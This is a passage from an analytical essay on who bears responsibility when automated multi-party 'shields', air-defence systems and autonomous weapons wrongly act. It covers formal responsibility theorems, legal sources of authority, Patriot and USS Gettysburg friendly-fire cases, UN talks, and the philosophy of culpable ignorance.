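A designer might have the opposite worry, that two or more agents will be responsible for the same outcome and each will blame the others. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, consider procedures with two or more possible outcomes in which agents move one at a time and know all earlier moves. They prove that any such procedure that never diffuses responsibility in this way must be an elected dictatorship. With only two agents, one must be a dictator from the start.

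When agents take turns, whoever makes the last real choice is responsible for the result. If a detector could have ended the matter by staying silent, and the supplier then chose to cut the laboratory off, either of them could have prevented the cut-off. The rule avoids this by letting earlier agents choose who decides, but not settle the matter themselves.

An elected dictatorship ensures that somebody is responsible, but it can still produce diffusion, where more than one party is responsible. In Naumov and Tao's simplified version of the US Constitution, Congress is a dictator because it can reject any bill and can pass any bill over the president's veto. But if the president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, either of them could have made it law, so both are responsible for its failure.

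The diffusion theorem does not cover simultaneous votes. When three people vote on paper and the majority wins, no one can guarantee either result, because the other two may outvote them. No one is ever responsible, so every outcome is a void. The ballot avoids diffusion, in which two people are responsible together, only for that reason. The theorem about voids allows simultaneous moves, so it does apply to the ballot.

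### Three rules for three services

Suppose three services with different principals decide at the same time whether to cut off a laboratory. They can err by cutting off a harmless laboratory (wrongful action) or by leaving a weapon-maker alone (wrongful inaction).

Responsibility can also be measured by degree. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern 2018, first appeared in 2003) bases the degree on how close a vote came to being decisive. Let *k* be the smallest number of other votes that would have to change to make this one decisive. The degree of responsibility is then 1/(*k* + 1), or 0 if the vote did not help cause the result. When a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. When the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six voters in the majority has a degree of 1. Under a two-of-three rule, a 3–0 vote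 gives each service a degree of 1/2, and a 2–1 vote gives each service in the majority a degree of 1.

| Rule for acting | Mistake | Responsible on Naumov and Tao's test | Degree on Chockler and Halpern's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must agree | Wrongful action | All three | 1 each |
| All must agree | Wrongful inaction | Nobody | 1 for a lone refuser, 1/2 each for two, 1/3 each for three |
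| Any one suffices | Wrongful action | Nobody | 1 for a lone trigger, 1/2 each for two, 1/3 each for three |
| Any one suffices | Wrongful inaction | All three | 1 each |
| Two of three | Wrongful action | Nobody | 1/2 each if 3–0, 1 for each of the two if 2–1 |
| Two of three | Wrongful inaction | Nobody | 1/2 each if 3–0, 1 for each of the two if 2–1 |

Under Naumov and Tao's test, requiring unanimity makes everyone responsible for wrongful action and nobody responsible for wrongful inaction. Letting any one service trigger the shield reverses this, and a majority rule leaves nobody responsible in either case. Assuming that each of the two detectors in the laboratory case could only report 70% or stay silent, they worked under the unanimity rule, so both detection companies are responsible for the lost batch under this test.

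These results also depend on who owns the services. If one company owns two of the three services under the majority rule, it can guarantee either outcome, which makes it a dictator even though the rule hasn't changed. A regulator who counted services instead of owners would miss this.

Rules this simple are easy to check by hand, but a real shield might combine its services by a long formula full of exceptions. Jiang and Naumov study procedures in which each agent acts once, in a fixed order. They prove that checking such a formula for voids or for diffusion belongs to classes of problems that computer scientists do not expect to solve efficiently in general. Thirty services that each answer yes or no can produce more than a billion combinations of answers.

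### The lone trigger

The two measures disagree most sharply when any one service can trigger the shield. Suppose one service wrongly flags a harmless laboratory and the other two correctly do not. Under Naumov and Tao's test, the service that flagged it is not responsible, because it could not have guaranteed the laboratory's safety when either of the others might have flagged it too. Chockler and Halpern's measure keeps the others' votes as they actually were, so the one flag was decisive and the service that raised it has the full degree of responsibility, 1.

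The second verdict seems clearly better. Thompson rejected the excuse that somebody else would have done the harm anyway. This excuse is even weaker because, although somebody else could have cut the laboratory off, nobody else would have.

Making the services act in turn helps only sometimes. If the lone trigger goes last, after seeing the other two stay silent, it is responsible because it could have guaranteed the laboratory's safety. It is not responsible if it goes first. Jiang and Naumov give a similar example about clemency. In many US states, a prisoner on death row can be spared only if both a clemency board and the governor support it. If neither does and the prisoner later proves innocent, neither is responsible for the execution under this test, whichever decided first.

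The paper also mentions a different notion, "seeing to it", under which an agent is responsible if its own action was enough to guarantee the outcome. This covers a service that triggers the action alone, and one that blocks a justified action under the unanimity rule. It doesn't identify a responsible service in a majority vote, because no single vote guarantees the outcome.

An agent's degree of responsibility doesn't depend on what it knew, so Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility the agent should have expected to have, given what it knew when it acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

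In the laboratory case, the cut-off needed both reports, so each detection company has a degree of responsibility of 1. Suppose one company believed that when its detector wrongly flagged a laboratory, the other company's detector would do the same only one time in ten. Its degree of blame is then 0.1. If it had known that both detectors used the same list, it would have expected them to make this mistake together almost every time, and its degree of blame would be close to 1. Chockler and Halpern also allow the calculation to use what someone should have known, as when a doctor prescribes a drug without checking the patient's blood pressure. Most of the argument over the company's blame would then be about whether it should have found out about the list.

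Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the degree of responsibility matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. That is some reason to prefer this measure to a test that assigns no responsibility to the lone trigger. But it is an incomplete account of moral responsibility because it deliberately ignores people's intentions and whether they had better alternatives.

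The measure also shows a conflict between reliability and individual responsibility. Chockler and Halpern point out that no component of a fault-tolerant system should have a high degree of responsibility for an outcome. If a shield has 21 detectors and acts when 11 agree, a unanimous vote gives each detector a degree of 1/11. This redundancy limits the damage one faulty detector can do, but if all 21 are wrong, perhaps because they rely on the same source, no company has a degree of responsibility above 1/11.

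### The accountability horizon

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) presents a broader impossibility result about people and AI systems that influence one another in a loop. In a shield, for example, a detector might flag laboratories, a ranking service might sort the flags, and a human analyst's verdicts might go back to the detector and change what it flags next.

They measure an AI system's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often the system acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. The other is how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. The loop's autonomy is the lowest figure for any AI system in it. They then require any acceptable allocation of responsibility to meet four conditions:

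- Only agents who had a causal effect on the outcome receive a share.
- No agent's share exceeds the probability with which it could foresee the outcome.
- At least one agent receives more than a trivial share.
- The shares add up to 1.

Suppose that the loop has three members and an autonomy of 0.8. Agents outside the loop have no causal effect on the outcome in the model, so they receive no responsibility. Each member has to predict systems that are largely opaque to it, so Tibebu and Shemtaga cap its foresight, and therefore its share of responsibility, at 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The three shares total at most 0.6, so at least 0.4 of the responsibility can't be assigned to anyone. More generally, the shares of *n* members with autonomy *a* total at most *n*(1 − *a*). This total is less than 1 whenever *a* is above 1 − 1/*n*, a threshold that Tibebu and Shemtaga call the accountability horizon.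 For three members, the threshold is about 0.67.

The theorem does not apply to the original laboratory case, because that case had no loop. When there is a loop, the arithmetic is simple and correct, so the theorem's conclusion holds if its premises do.

The cap on foresight is the least convincing, and it cannot hold for every outcome. If the loop either cuts a laboratory off or leaves it alone, each member's probabilities for those two outcomes must add up to 1, so they cannot both be 0.2 or less. The proof infers a low probability for the outcome from having little information about the other systems, but somebody who knows only that the loop cuts off nine laboratories in ten can predict the next cut-off quite well. At best, the cap applies to outcomes that were already unlikely.

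Making responsibility proportional to probability seems a poor principle even for unlikely outcomes. A driver who runs a red light might have a 1% chance of hitting someone, but if that happens, few people would limit the driver's responsibility to 1%. Tibebu and Shemtaga appeal to the idea that "ought implies can", but that idea excuses people only from what they could not have foreseen or avoided, and does not make their responsibility proportional to the odds.

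I also see no reason why responsibility must add up to exactly 1.

If two people push a car off a cliff together, each can be fully responsible for it, so total responsibility can exceed 1. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, the six voters who win an election 6–5 have a degree of 1 each, or 6 in total. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite joint and several liability in favour of full allocation, but that doctrine makes each defendant liable for the whole harm rather than for a share of a total of 1. A total below 1 can be acceptable too, since some of the harm may have been bad luck. Tibebu and Shemtaga calculate that if an allocation has to cover only a fraction *g* of the responsibility, the threshold rises to 1 − *g*/*n*. If *g* is 0.6, the threshold for three members is 0.8, and the example no longer exceeds it.

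The remaining premise excludes whoever deployed the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga consider outcomes that depend only on the loop's members, and show that these exist by holding the loop fixed and changing what outsiders do. But the organisation that set up the loop, chose its level of autonomy and could have switched it off plainly affected what happened. It appears to have had no effect only because the model starts after deployment. If the model included the decision to deploy, the organisation could take some of the missing 0.4, and without the cap on foresight it could take all of it.

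The formula also has an odd consequence. Adding two human clerks to the loop of three would raise the most responsibility its members can take from 0.6 to 1, so the impossibility would disappear. This is strange because the problem is supposed to come from having too many participants. The threshold is very high in practice. To pass 0.67, every AI system in the loop must act outside what its supervisor would approve more than two-thirds of the time, and an operator who tolerated that would be easy to criticise.

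Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge several of these limits. They accept that the impossibility disappears if there is no loop, or if a causal contribution by the group as a whole is enough. They also say their simulations of 3,000 invented systems test only the model's internal consistency. They maintain that no amount of auditing or transparency can help at a fixed level of autonomy, but in their model, transparency lowers autonomy. If a system scores 0.9 on both components, its autonomy is 0.81. Tools that reduced the independence of its beliefs to 0.7 would lower its autonomy to 0.63, below the threshold for three members.

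### Responsibility without full control

Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, set less demanding conditions for responsibility than Naumov and Tao do. The agent must be capable of acting intentionally, must have contributed to the outcome, and must have had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. The agent need not have been able to prevent the outcome alone. An action contributes if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that together were enough for the outcome.

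Under the two-of-three rule, any two votes are enough to trigger the action. In a 3–0 vote, each vote is a necessary part of such a pair, and each service could have voted no, so all three are responsible. When any one service is enough, a service that triggers the action alone is also responsible. This removes the responsibility void in both cases.

The officials who cut off a laboratory after voting on three separate conditions are harder to judge. Each could have avoided contributing by voting no on every condition, including the two they believed were met. Braham and van Hees consider such strategic voting a reasonable option, so they find no responsibility void. Misreporting is a less attractive option in a shield. If a detector reported 30% when its estimate was 70%, because its owner wanted to steer the final result, the combining service would base its calculation on a false estimate.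 If misreporting is not a reasonable option, there is a responsibility void after all.

They do accept that genuine voids can occur when people fail to coordinate. Two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, and each has to guess between a station and a café. If they guess differently, they miss each other, though neither could have made a choice more likely to bring them together. The same could happen to two interceptors that must each choose between two incoming drones without communicating. If both choose the same drone, the other drone gets through, though neither interceptor had a better option. The obvious remedy is to assign targets in advance.

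In their own impossibility theorem, Braham and van Hees show that when a procedure has at least three possible outcomes, only a dictatorship can avoid both voids and "fragmentation", where the responsible agents are responsible for different features of the outcome. Suppose that services vote on whether to destroy a laboratory's equipment, block its orders or do nothing, and a tie-break leads to destruction. A service that voted to block the orders may be responsible for the fact that the shield acted against the laboratory, but not for the destruction. This makes it harder to compare how much each service owes. Braham and van Hees would still rather accept fragmentation than voids, and accepting it seems reasonable if it avoids a dictator.

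A method for dividing responsibility can also guarantee that none is left unassigned. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, use the Shapley value, a standard method for dividing a joint result among contributors. They add the agents one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much each agent's conduct raises the probability of the harm. They assume that any agent not yet added is doing its best to prevent the harm.

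In Mu and Najib's example, two vehicles approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. If they had tried to brake, one would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.6. They would still have crashed with probability 0.12, so only the remaining 0.88 is attributable to their choices. Their method assigns 0.64 to the vehicle with the better chance of stopping and 0.24 to the other, which add up to 0.88. Mu and Najib do not claim to have formalised moral responsibility, but their method shows how easily a void can disappear when the definition changes.

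### What depends on the definition

Applying the four definitions to the same wrongful actions gives quite different answers.

| Wrongful action | Naumov and Tao | Chockler and Halpern | Braham and van Hees | Mu and Najib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All must agree, and all three vote to act | All three | 1 each | All three | 1/3 each |
| Any one suffices, and one acts | Nobody | 1 for the trigger | The trigger | 1 for the trigger |
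| Two of three, and all three vote to act | Nobody | 1/2 each | All three | 1/3 each |

Naumov and Tao prove a fact about control that holds whatever "responsible" means. In a shield with two outcomes, where everyone knows the earlier moves, either somebody always gets the chance to settle the matter alone, or some outcome can occur that no single participant could have ruled out. Designers who refuse to have a dictator must accept the possibility of such an outcome, but they can choose whether it affects wrongful actions, missed threats or both. The outcome is a responsibility void only if we assume that people answer only for what they could have ruled out alone, and the lone trigger is a good reason to reject that assumption. The accountability horizon is less relevant to shields, because its impossibility result disappears without the cap on foresight and the requirement that shares sum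 to 1.

None of the theorems determines which choices belong in the model. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) makes the general point that a situation does not necessarily have one right causal model. If the combining organisation in the laboratory case was free to publish any figure, it could have guaranteed either outcome, because the supplier and the host obeyed automatically. That makes it a dictator in the formal sense, although nobody at the organisation ever considered the laboratory. If it was bound to its formula, it had no choice and is left out of the analysis. If the model starts with the health ministry's approval of the 80% rule, the ministry is responsible for every wrongful cut-off under that rule, because it could have prevented them all by refusing approval.

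## Who may authorise a shield to act

The health ministry's approval of the 80% rule suggests that people decide what a shield does when they adopt its rules, which is a simple reply to the worry that nobody decides. Similarly, a parliament sets the speed limit and the fine, a speed camera applies them, and few motorists complain that their fines are unauthorised.

### The standing-rule argument

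In full, the argument runs as follows:

- Every protective action a shield takes follows from a standing rule.
- Whoever validly adopts a rule authorises everything done in accordance with it.
- Some identifiable person or body validly adopted the shield's rules.
- Therefore that person or body authorised this action, and is its decider.

Even if the rest of the argument is true, it does not show that the ministry was the decider. A decider considers a particular action and can refuse it, and the ministry never considered the laboratory. At most, the argument shows that the ministry was an authoriser. That would still be useful, because the laboratory would know whose permission the suppliers were acting on.

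Diplomats have had almost the same dispute about autonomous weapons. In a United Nations transcript, one delegation argues that what matters is who chooses the target, regardless of when the weapon strikes. On this view, if the people planning an attack have picked a specific target, a human has already made the critical judgement. This seems right for a missile sent to coordinates that an officer chose last week, but a rule that only describes a kind of target is different. Under the draft *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), where states hold these talks, a weapon could count as autonomous even if a human operator had set the parameters of its targets, as a rule like "any customer above 80%" does.

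Rules usually specify what triggers a protective action, but often not what results from it. Suppose an insurer suspends insurance for any laboratory that two suppliers have dropped, and a landlord may end the lease of any tenant without insurance. Two suppliers drop a laboratory, and it loses its insurance, then its lease, and closes for good. Everyone followed a rule, but no rule mentions closing a laboratory, and the ministry had approved only an interruption of supplies. Even if that approval extended to foreseeable consequences, it might not extend to the closure, because organisations in a supply chain often cannot see what happens two steps away.

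Whether adopting a rule authorises all its applications depends on the rule's wording. If the ministry's rule covers anyone whose *published* probability exceeds 80%, it covers the laboratory, whose published figure was 84%. But the right figure on the evidence was 70%, so if the rule refers to that probability instead, the suppliers would have acted without authority, although their software would have behaved identically. Software can only apply the first wording, because it can only read the published figure, but ministers may well think they adopted the second.

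The law sometimes extends authority to mistakes. In *Maryland v. Garrison* (1987), police in Baltimore had a warrant to search a third-floor flat and did not know that the floor contained two. They searched the wrong one and found drugs. The US Supreme Court upheld the search because the mistake was reasonable, but added that the officers had to stop as soon as they realised the risk of error. So the warrant covered the mistake only while the people carrying it out could notice it and were obliged to stop. A shield without a decider has nobody to notice a mistake and stop. Its makers could program it to halt when two detectors share a source, but only if they had anticipated that problem.

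The assumption that one identifiable body adopted the rules fails when several bodies adopt them piecemeal. Suppose the ministry set the threshold, an industry consortium chose the combining formula, each detection company chose its own data, and the cloud host's lawyers decided that a cut-off would close an account rather than suspend it. Each choice was valid, but the loss depended on several of them together, and nobody adopted the combination. The best reply is that whoever joined last adopted the whole by joining, but this works only if they knew the other rules. A regulator could make sure they did by refusing to approve any part until somebody submits the assembled shield for approval. This would give one body more power than some advocates of a multipolar shield would like, though a power to approve rules is much weaker than a power to command.

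Updates cause trouble even with a single adopter. Suppose that when the ministry approved the rule, 10 of every 100 laboratories above the threshold were harmless. A detection company then replaces its model, and the number rises to 30. The rule has not changed, but the share of harmless laboratories among those it cuts off has tripled. It is hard to believe that the ministry authorised this. The GGE on LAWS draft calls for a fresh legal review of any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. American medical regulators approve some AI devices together with a plan of the changes the maker may make later. Both methods depend on the responsible body hearing about the change, but a ministry might never learn that a supplier's supplier had updated a model.

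The argument therefore succeeds for a fairly narrow kind of rule, one that a single body adopts whole, that names its inputs and versions, and that describes its effects as well as its trigger. The experts' draft also suggests limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a system may undertake by itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) supports a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. The same test would be reasonable for a civilian shield, and a rule that allows any number of cut-offs, anywhere, for an unlimited time would fail it.

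### Where the right to adopt a rule comes from

Careful drafting does not give anyone the right to adopt a rule. The possible sources of that right differ widely in what they can cover.

| Source of authority | Can it cover a class of actions in advance? | Does it reach people outside the jurisdiction? |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Yes, within constitutional limits | It may forbid conduct abroad, but enforcement there needs the other state's consent |
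| Court order | Only if the judge describes the targets fairly closely | Rarely, without help from foreign courts or companies |
| Consent of those protected | Yes, for burdens on the people who consent | Only people who consent |
| Contract | Yes | The parties, wherever they are, and nobody else |
| Right to defend others | Poorly, because it depends on the facts at the time | Morally yes, but local law governs its use |
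| Self-defence between states | Standing orders can prepare for it, but each use needs its own justification | Yes |
| UN Security Council | Yes | Yes |

Statute is the natural basis for a national shield, but a law can be unconstitutional even if parliament passes it properly and names the decider in advance. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a provision that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state may not kill innocent passengers to save people on the ground.

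Consent and contract are easy to confuse. The citizens whom a shield protects can accept the risk of false alarms against themselves, but they cannot accept it on behalf of a foreign laboratory. The laboratory can accept it by signing the DNA supplier's terms, which might allow suspension above 80%. For mild actions, contract is probably the most useful source of authority, since it applies in advance and across borders. But it mostly allows companies to withdraw their own help. No contract between a supplier and a cloud host could entitle either of them to wreck a stranger's equipment. (A laboratory that finds the same clause in every supplier's terms may also doubt that it agreed to anything, which is a question about legitimacy.)

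Anyone may defend others, but it is hard to do so by a rule set in advance. Edward and Bertha Briney, a couple in Iowa, rigged a shotgun to fire at whoever opened a bedroom door in an empty farmhouse. In 1967 it hit Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and jars. The Iowa Supreme Court ruled against the Brineys in 1971, on the principle that owners may not do with a device what they could not lawfully do in person. They could not lawfully have shot Katko in person, because nobody in the empty house was in danger. The principle still allows a device that does only what a defender who was present could lawfully do. But the Brineys decided to shoot before they knew who would come, and their gun would have fired at a thief or a murderer alike.

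Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and other states may help a victim that asks them to. In 1841 Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote that the need for self-defence must leave "no moment for deliberation". An automated interceptor that destroys an incoming missile fits this standard fairly well. A strike on a foreign laboratory that might finish a weapon in six months leaves time to deliberate, and many lawyers doubt that self-defence covers it. Because the right belongs to states, a company cannot invoke it on its own behalf.

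The Security Council could in principle authorise a worldwide shield against a whole class of threats. It came closest in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which required every state to adopt laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to private groups but left enforcement to national authorities. Authorising force in advance against targets not yet identified would be a much bigger step, and any of the five permanent members could veto it.

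A shield of many services would probably need several of these sources of authority. The supplier might rely on a contract, a network operator on a statute, and a military unit on self-defence when it destroys drones. Permission for one action does not authorise the others, even if the same published probability triggers them all.

### What companies may do to other people's systems

Companies need little permission to protect their own systems. They can refuse orders, close accounts within their terms and drop hostile traffic. But the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 broadly forbids them from entering somebody else's computer without authorisation. The Act exempts lawfully authorised work by law-enforcement and intelligence agencies, but it has no exception for self-defence. So a bank that traces its stolen data to a server may not break in and delete the data. This protects innocent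 people as well as thieves, because attackers often work through hijacked machines, and the server might belong to a hospital.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows companies to run "defensive measures" on their own systems and on those of anyone who consents in writing. It excludes measures that destroy a third party's system or break into it. The act expired at the start of October 2025 because Congress had not renewed it, and about six weeks later Congress restored it for only a short period. Automated defences could easily have kept running during the gap, so a shield that relies on a statute for its authority needs somebody to switch it off when the statute ends.

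Some American politicians want companies to do more against hackers. Representative Tom Graves introduced a bill in 2017, and again in 2019, to let victims of hacking enter an attacker's network after notifying the FBI, but it never passed. In its cyber strategy of March 2026, the Trump administration promised incentives for companies to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. This policy is more favourable to such action than earlier policy was, but a strategy cannot override criminal law, so a company that wants to disrupt someone else's system still needs the owner's consent, a court order, or a role in an operation that the government has lawfully authorised.

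Court orders have worked surprisingly well. In February 2010 Microsoft persuaded a federal judge in Virginia to have 277 internet domains disconnected because criminals were using them to control Waledac, a network of infected computers. The domains ended in ".com", so an American company, Verisign, could disconnect them. This affected infected computers around the world without Microsoft having to enter anyone's machine. Court orders may therefore reach further than the table suggests when the targets depend on a company within the court's jurisdiction.

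The government can obtain similar powers over many machines at once. Since 2016, federal rules have allowed a single judge to authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more judicial districts. In April 2021 the FBI used a warrant to delete hackers' tools from hundreds of American mail servers without asking the owners. That warrant came fairly close to authorising a class of protective actions, except that the judge saw a description of the operation and the operation ended.

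A judge's approval does not prevent wrongful neutralizations. In June 2014 a judge who had heard only Microsoft's side gave it control of 22 domains belonging to No-IP, a small company whose customers included criminals. Microsoft intended to block only about 18,000 malicious addresses and let the rest through, but its system failed to handle the traffic properly, and according to No-IP, millions of innocent users lost service. The judge had authorised the seizure but not the outage. No-IP at least knew to contact Microsoft, which blamed a technical error, returned the domains within days and settled.

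### Air defence

Air-defence crews already use lethal force under standing rules, with very little time to think. The American Patriot system tracks objects by radar, and its software classifies them by features such as speed and flight path. It also sends a radio query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. In some modes the crew must approve each launch, but in automatic mode the system fires unless someone stops it.

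On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The British board of inquiry found that the software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed, so it did not answer the battery's identification query. The criteria for identifying such missiles were also very broad, covering types from all over the world and not just those Iraq might have had.

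Engineers and commanders had settled the criteria and the rules of engagement long before that night. The crew fired in self-defence, which the rules let them do on their own authority. They had about a minute, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. They were also the only people well placed to stop the shot, because much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado because its path was changing. It recommended changes to the equipment, rules and training. No court martial of the crew or of those who set the criteria is publicly known.

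Ten days later Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. US Central Command concluded that the operators had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. By the time of the shootdown, crews were keeping their launchers on standby so that a human would have to act before any launch. According to the defence analyst Paul Scharre's reconstruction, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to be made ready when a false missile track appeared, and the system, which was in automatic mode, fired as soon as they were. Nobody had given an order to shoot. This happened inside one army with one chain of command, so having a single principal does not guarantee that anyone decides.

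In a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's identification equipment had performed badly, that batteries shared too little information with other units, and that the system was too automatic for the conditions. In 30 days, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,500 friendly flights for each missile. With some 60 batteries operating, even a tiny error rate was likely to kill somebody. Crews had applied rules suited to a massive missile attack when most of the traffic was friendly aircraft. A shield that looks for a few weapon-makers among many thousands of laboratories would have the same difficulty.

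These cases count against the common view that autonomy is easy in the air. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) writes that autonomous weapons may work in structured airspace, where targets are easy to tell apart, but not in close combat on the ground. He has good reason to worry about ground combat. As a platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, he authorised his men to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team had all pointed to the same conclusion. They hit the wrong location, and two American soldiers were wounded. He told his commander at once that it was his decision and his responsibility. Having a decider did not improve the combined evidence, but it was clear who had acted on it.

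A more recent air-defence case also had a decider, the captain of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*. In December 2024 he ordered his crew to fire at what he took to be cruise missiles over the Red Sea. They were American F/A-18s from the carrier his ship was protecting. The crew shot down one, whose two aviators ejected and survived, and fired a missile at another but missed. The Navy's investigation, published a year later, found that the ships and aircraft had trained together too little and that the captain's team had not challenged him forcefully enough. The Navy did not announce a court martial in the public summary.

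A human's approval can be a weak safeguard when that person relies on the same faulty information as the machine. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September 2026. But people on the spot can also refuse an order. The Foresight Institute notes that during the Cuban Missile Crisis, Vasili Arkhipov vetoed his submarine captain's decision to launch nuclear weapons. It also credits the Nuremberg trials with helping to establish that individuals must refuse clearly illegitimate orders. A service that applies a standing rule provides no such check on the people who adopted the rule.

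### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for over a decade. On 21 November 2026, its 128 parties agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Some governments had objected to the word "negotiate". Most states had wanted a legally binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were reluctant, and every decision needed consensus. The Stop Killer Robots coalition complained that the mandate includes no clear path to binding rules.

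The report that the experts adopted on 4 September describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the new wording could cover a loose network in which one node spots a target, another confirms it and a third fires, even if the nodes change from case to case. The group's chair said that the meaning had not really changed. If Sari is right, the armed part of a many-service shield could count as an autonomous weapon even though nobody designed it as one. If a company sells it sensor data, that product might then be subject to a legal review of new weapons. The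 laboratory case would still fall outside the definition, because cutting off DNA and computing kills nobody directly.

The principle that humans remain responsible is clear, but the details are weak. The December 2025 draft places legal obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, since "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". It also requires states to ensure individual accountability, including by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command. The UN General Assembly has likewise stressed the role of humans in the use of force. But the draft assumes that a chain of command exists, which makes sense for an army but offers little help with five organisations that take no orders from one another.

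The draft provisions on human control of autonomous weapons became weaker. In November 2024, the draft banned the use of these weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A year later, the draft described such judgement and control as "needed". Human Rights Watch (2026) asked for the word "human" to apply to both judgement and control. The transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the chair saying during the talks that he had trimmed one of the paragraphs on accountability to avoid interfering in states' internal matters. When he presented the adopted report a week later, he listed control and human judgement among its requirements, along with measures on responsibility and accountability.

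Governments already read that result differently. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Austria's delegate regrets the loss of important paragraphs and says humans must always remain in control. Russia's delegate accepts human control but wants each state to choose its form. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey states for the record that the text sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control at every phase. Stop Killer Robots argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

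Under Turkey's reading, a commander who adopts a careful standing rule and then leaves the system to apply it may already have exercised enough human judgement. That is much more doubtful under Austria's reading. The states now have until late 2028 to settle whether adopting a rule counts as controlling what the system does.

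## Who is morally answerable for a wrongful neutralization

A ministry can have the right to adopt the 80% rule and still deserve blame for adopting it carelessly, and a company with no authority over anyone can deserve more blame than the ministry. Philosophers disagree about who, if anyone, is to blame when connected systems do harm that nobody ordered. Some blame the people who built or connected the systems without enough care, and others blame the group as a whole. Some hold everyone involved responsible, whether or not they were at fault. Others think nothing important is missing if nobody is to blame.

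### Negligent individuals

Since Aristotle, most philosophers have thought that a person deserves blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and either knew what they were doing or were at fault for not knowing. Porter and colleagues note that it is less clear than usual whether the people who design, make and use AI meet these conditions.

Defenders of individual responsibility reply that people made the relevant choices earlier. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on human choices, not on the technology's complexity. In the laboratory case, nobody controlled the cut-off as it happened, but people at all five organisations had already chosen to connect their systems.

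The combining organisation could also have tested the connection. Suppose it had run both detectors on 1,000 laboratories known to be harmless, and each had wrongly flagged 50. If their errors were independent, the second detector would have flagged about 5% of the first detector's 50, or two or three laboratories. If it flagged 40 of them, the detectors almost certainly had something in common, and the formula was giving their agreement too much weight. An organisation that skips such an easy test and then publishes figures that suppliers act on automatically looks fairly clearly negligent.

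The knowledge condition can still fail. If one detection company adopted the shared list a month after the launch, a test at the launch would have found nothing. Even if the combining organisation repeated the test every week, a laboratory could lose its supplies the day after such a change. An error can get through even when the precautions are good enough.

A deeper dispute concerns people who never thought of the danger. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), Holly Smith described a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes, because he has not read a recent journal article that would have warned him. He means well when he treats the baby, so the fault seems to lie in his earlier failure to read. Gideon Rosen, in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004), argued that if the doctor did not realise then that he ought to be reading, we must also ask whether he was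 to blame for that ignorance. Rosen concluded that blame must trace back to a moment when somebody knowingly did wrong, and that we can rarely be confident of having found one. The engineer who noticed the shared list and kept quiet had such a moment, but an analyst who never thought about overlapping sources may not have. On Rosen's view, it would be rash to blame her.

George Sher took the opposite side in *Who Knew?* (2009). In one of his examples, a mother collecting her children from school gets caught up in a dispute and forgets the dog in her hot car. Most people blame her, though she never decided to take a risk. Sher's view seems to fit professional work better, where, as Thompson argued, ignorance of a common kind of mistake is a weak excuse.

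This works best when checking was somebody's job. Porter and colleagues propose that a role's duties should be clear, suited to the context, achievable in practice and compatible with the person's other duties. If a manager tells an analyst to "ensure quality", denies her access to the detectors' sources and pays her by the number of reports she processes, the analyst has a good excuse and the manager does not. Tracing blame upwards in this way usually leads to somebody within a single organisation, but when five organisations are involved, nobody has the job of assigning duties among them.

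The people who lack control tend not to be the same people who lack knowledge. Those who compiled the list could not have prevented the cut-off, and the DNA supplier could have refused its part but knew nothing about the list. One person's knowledge and another's control cannot be combined to make anyone blameworthy, because the same person must have both.

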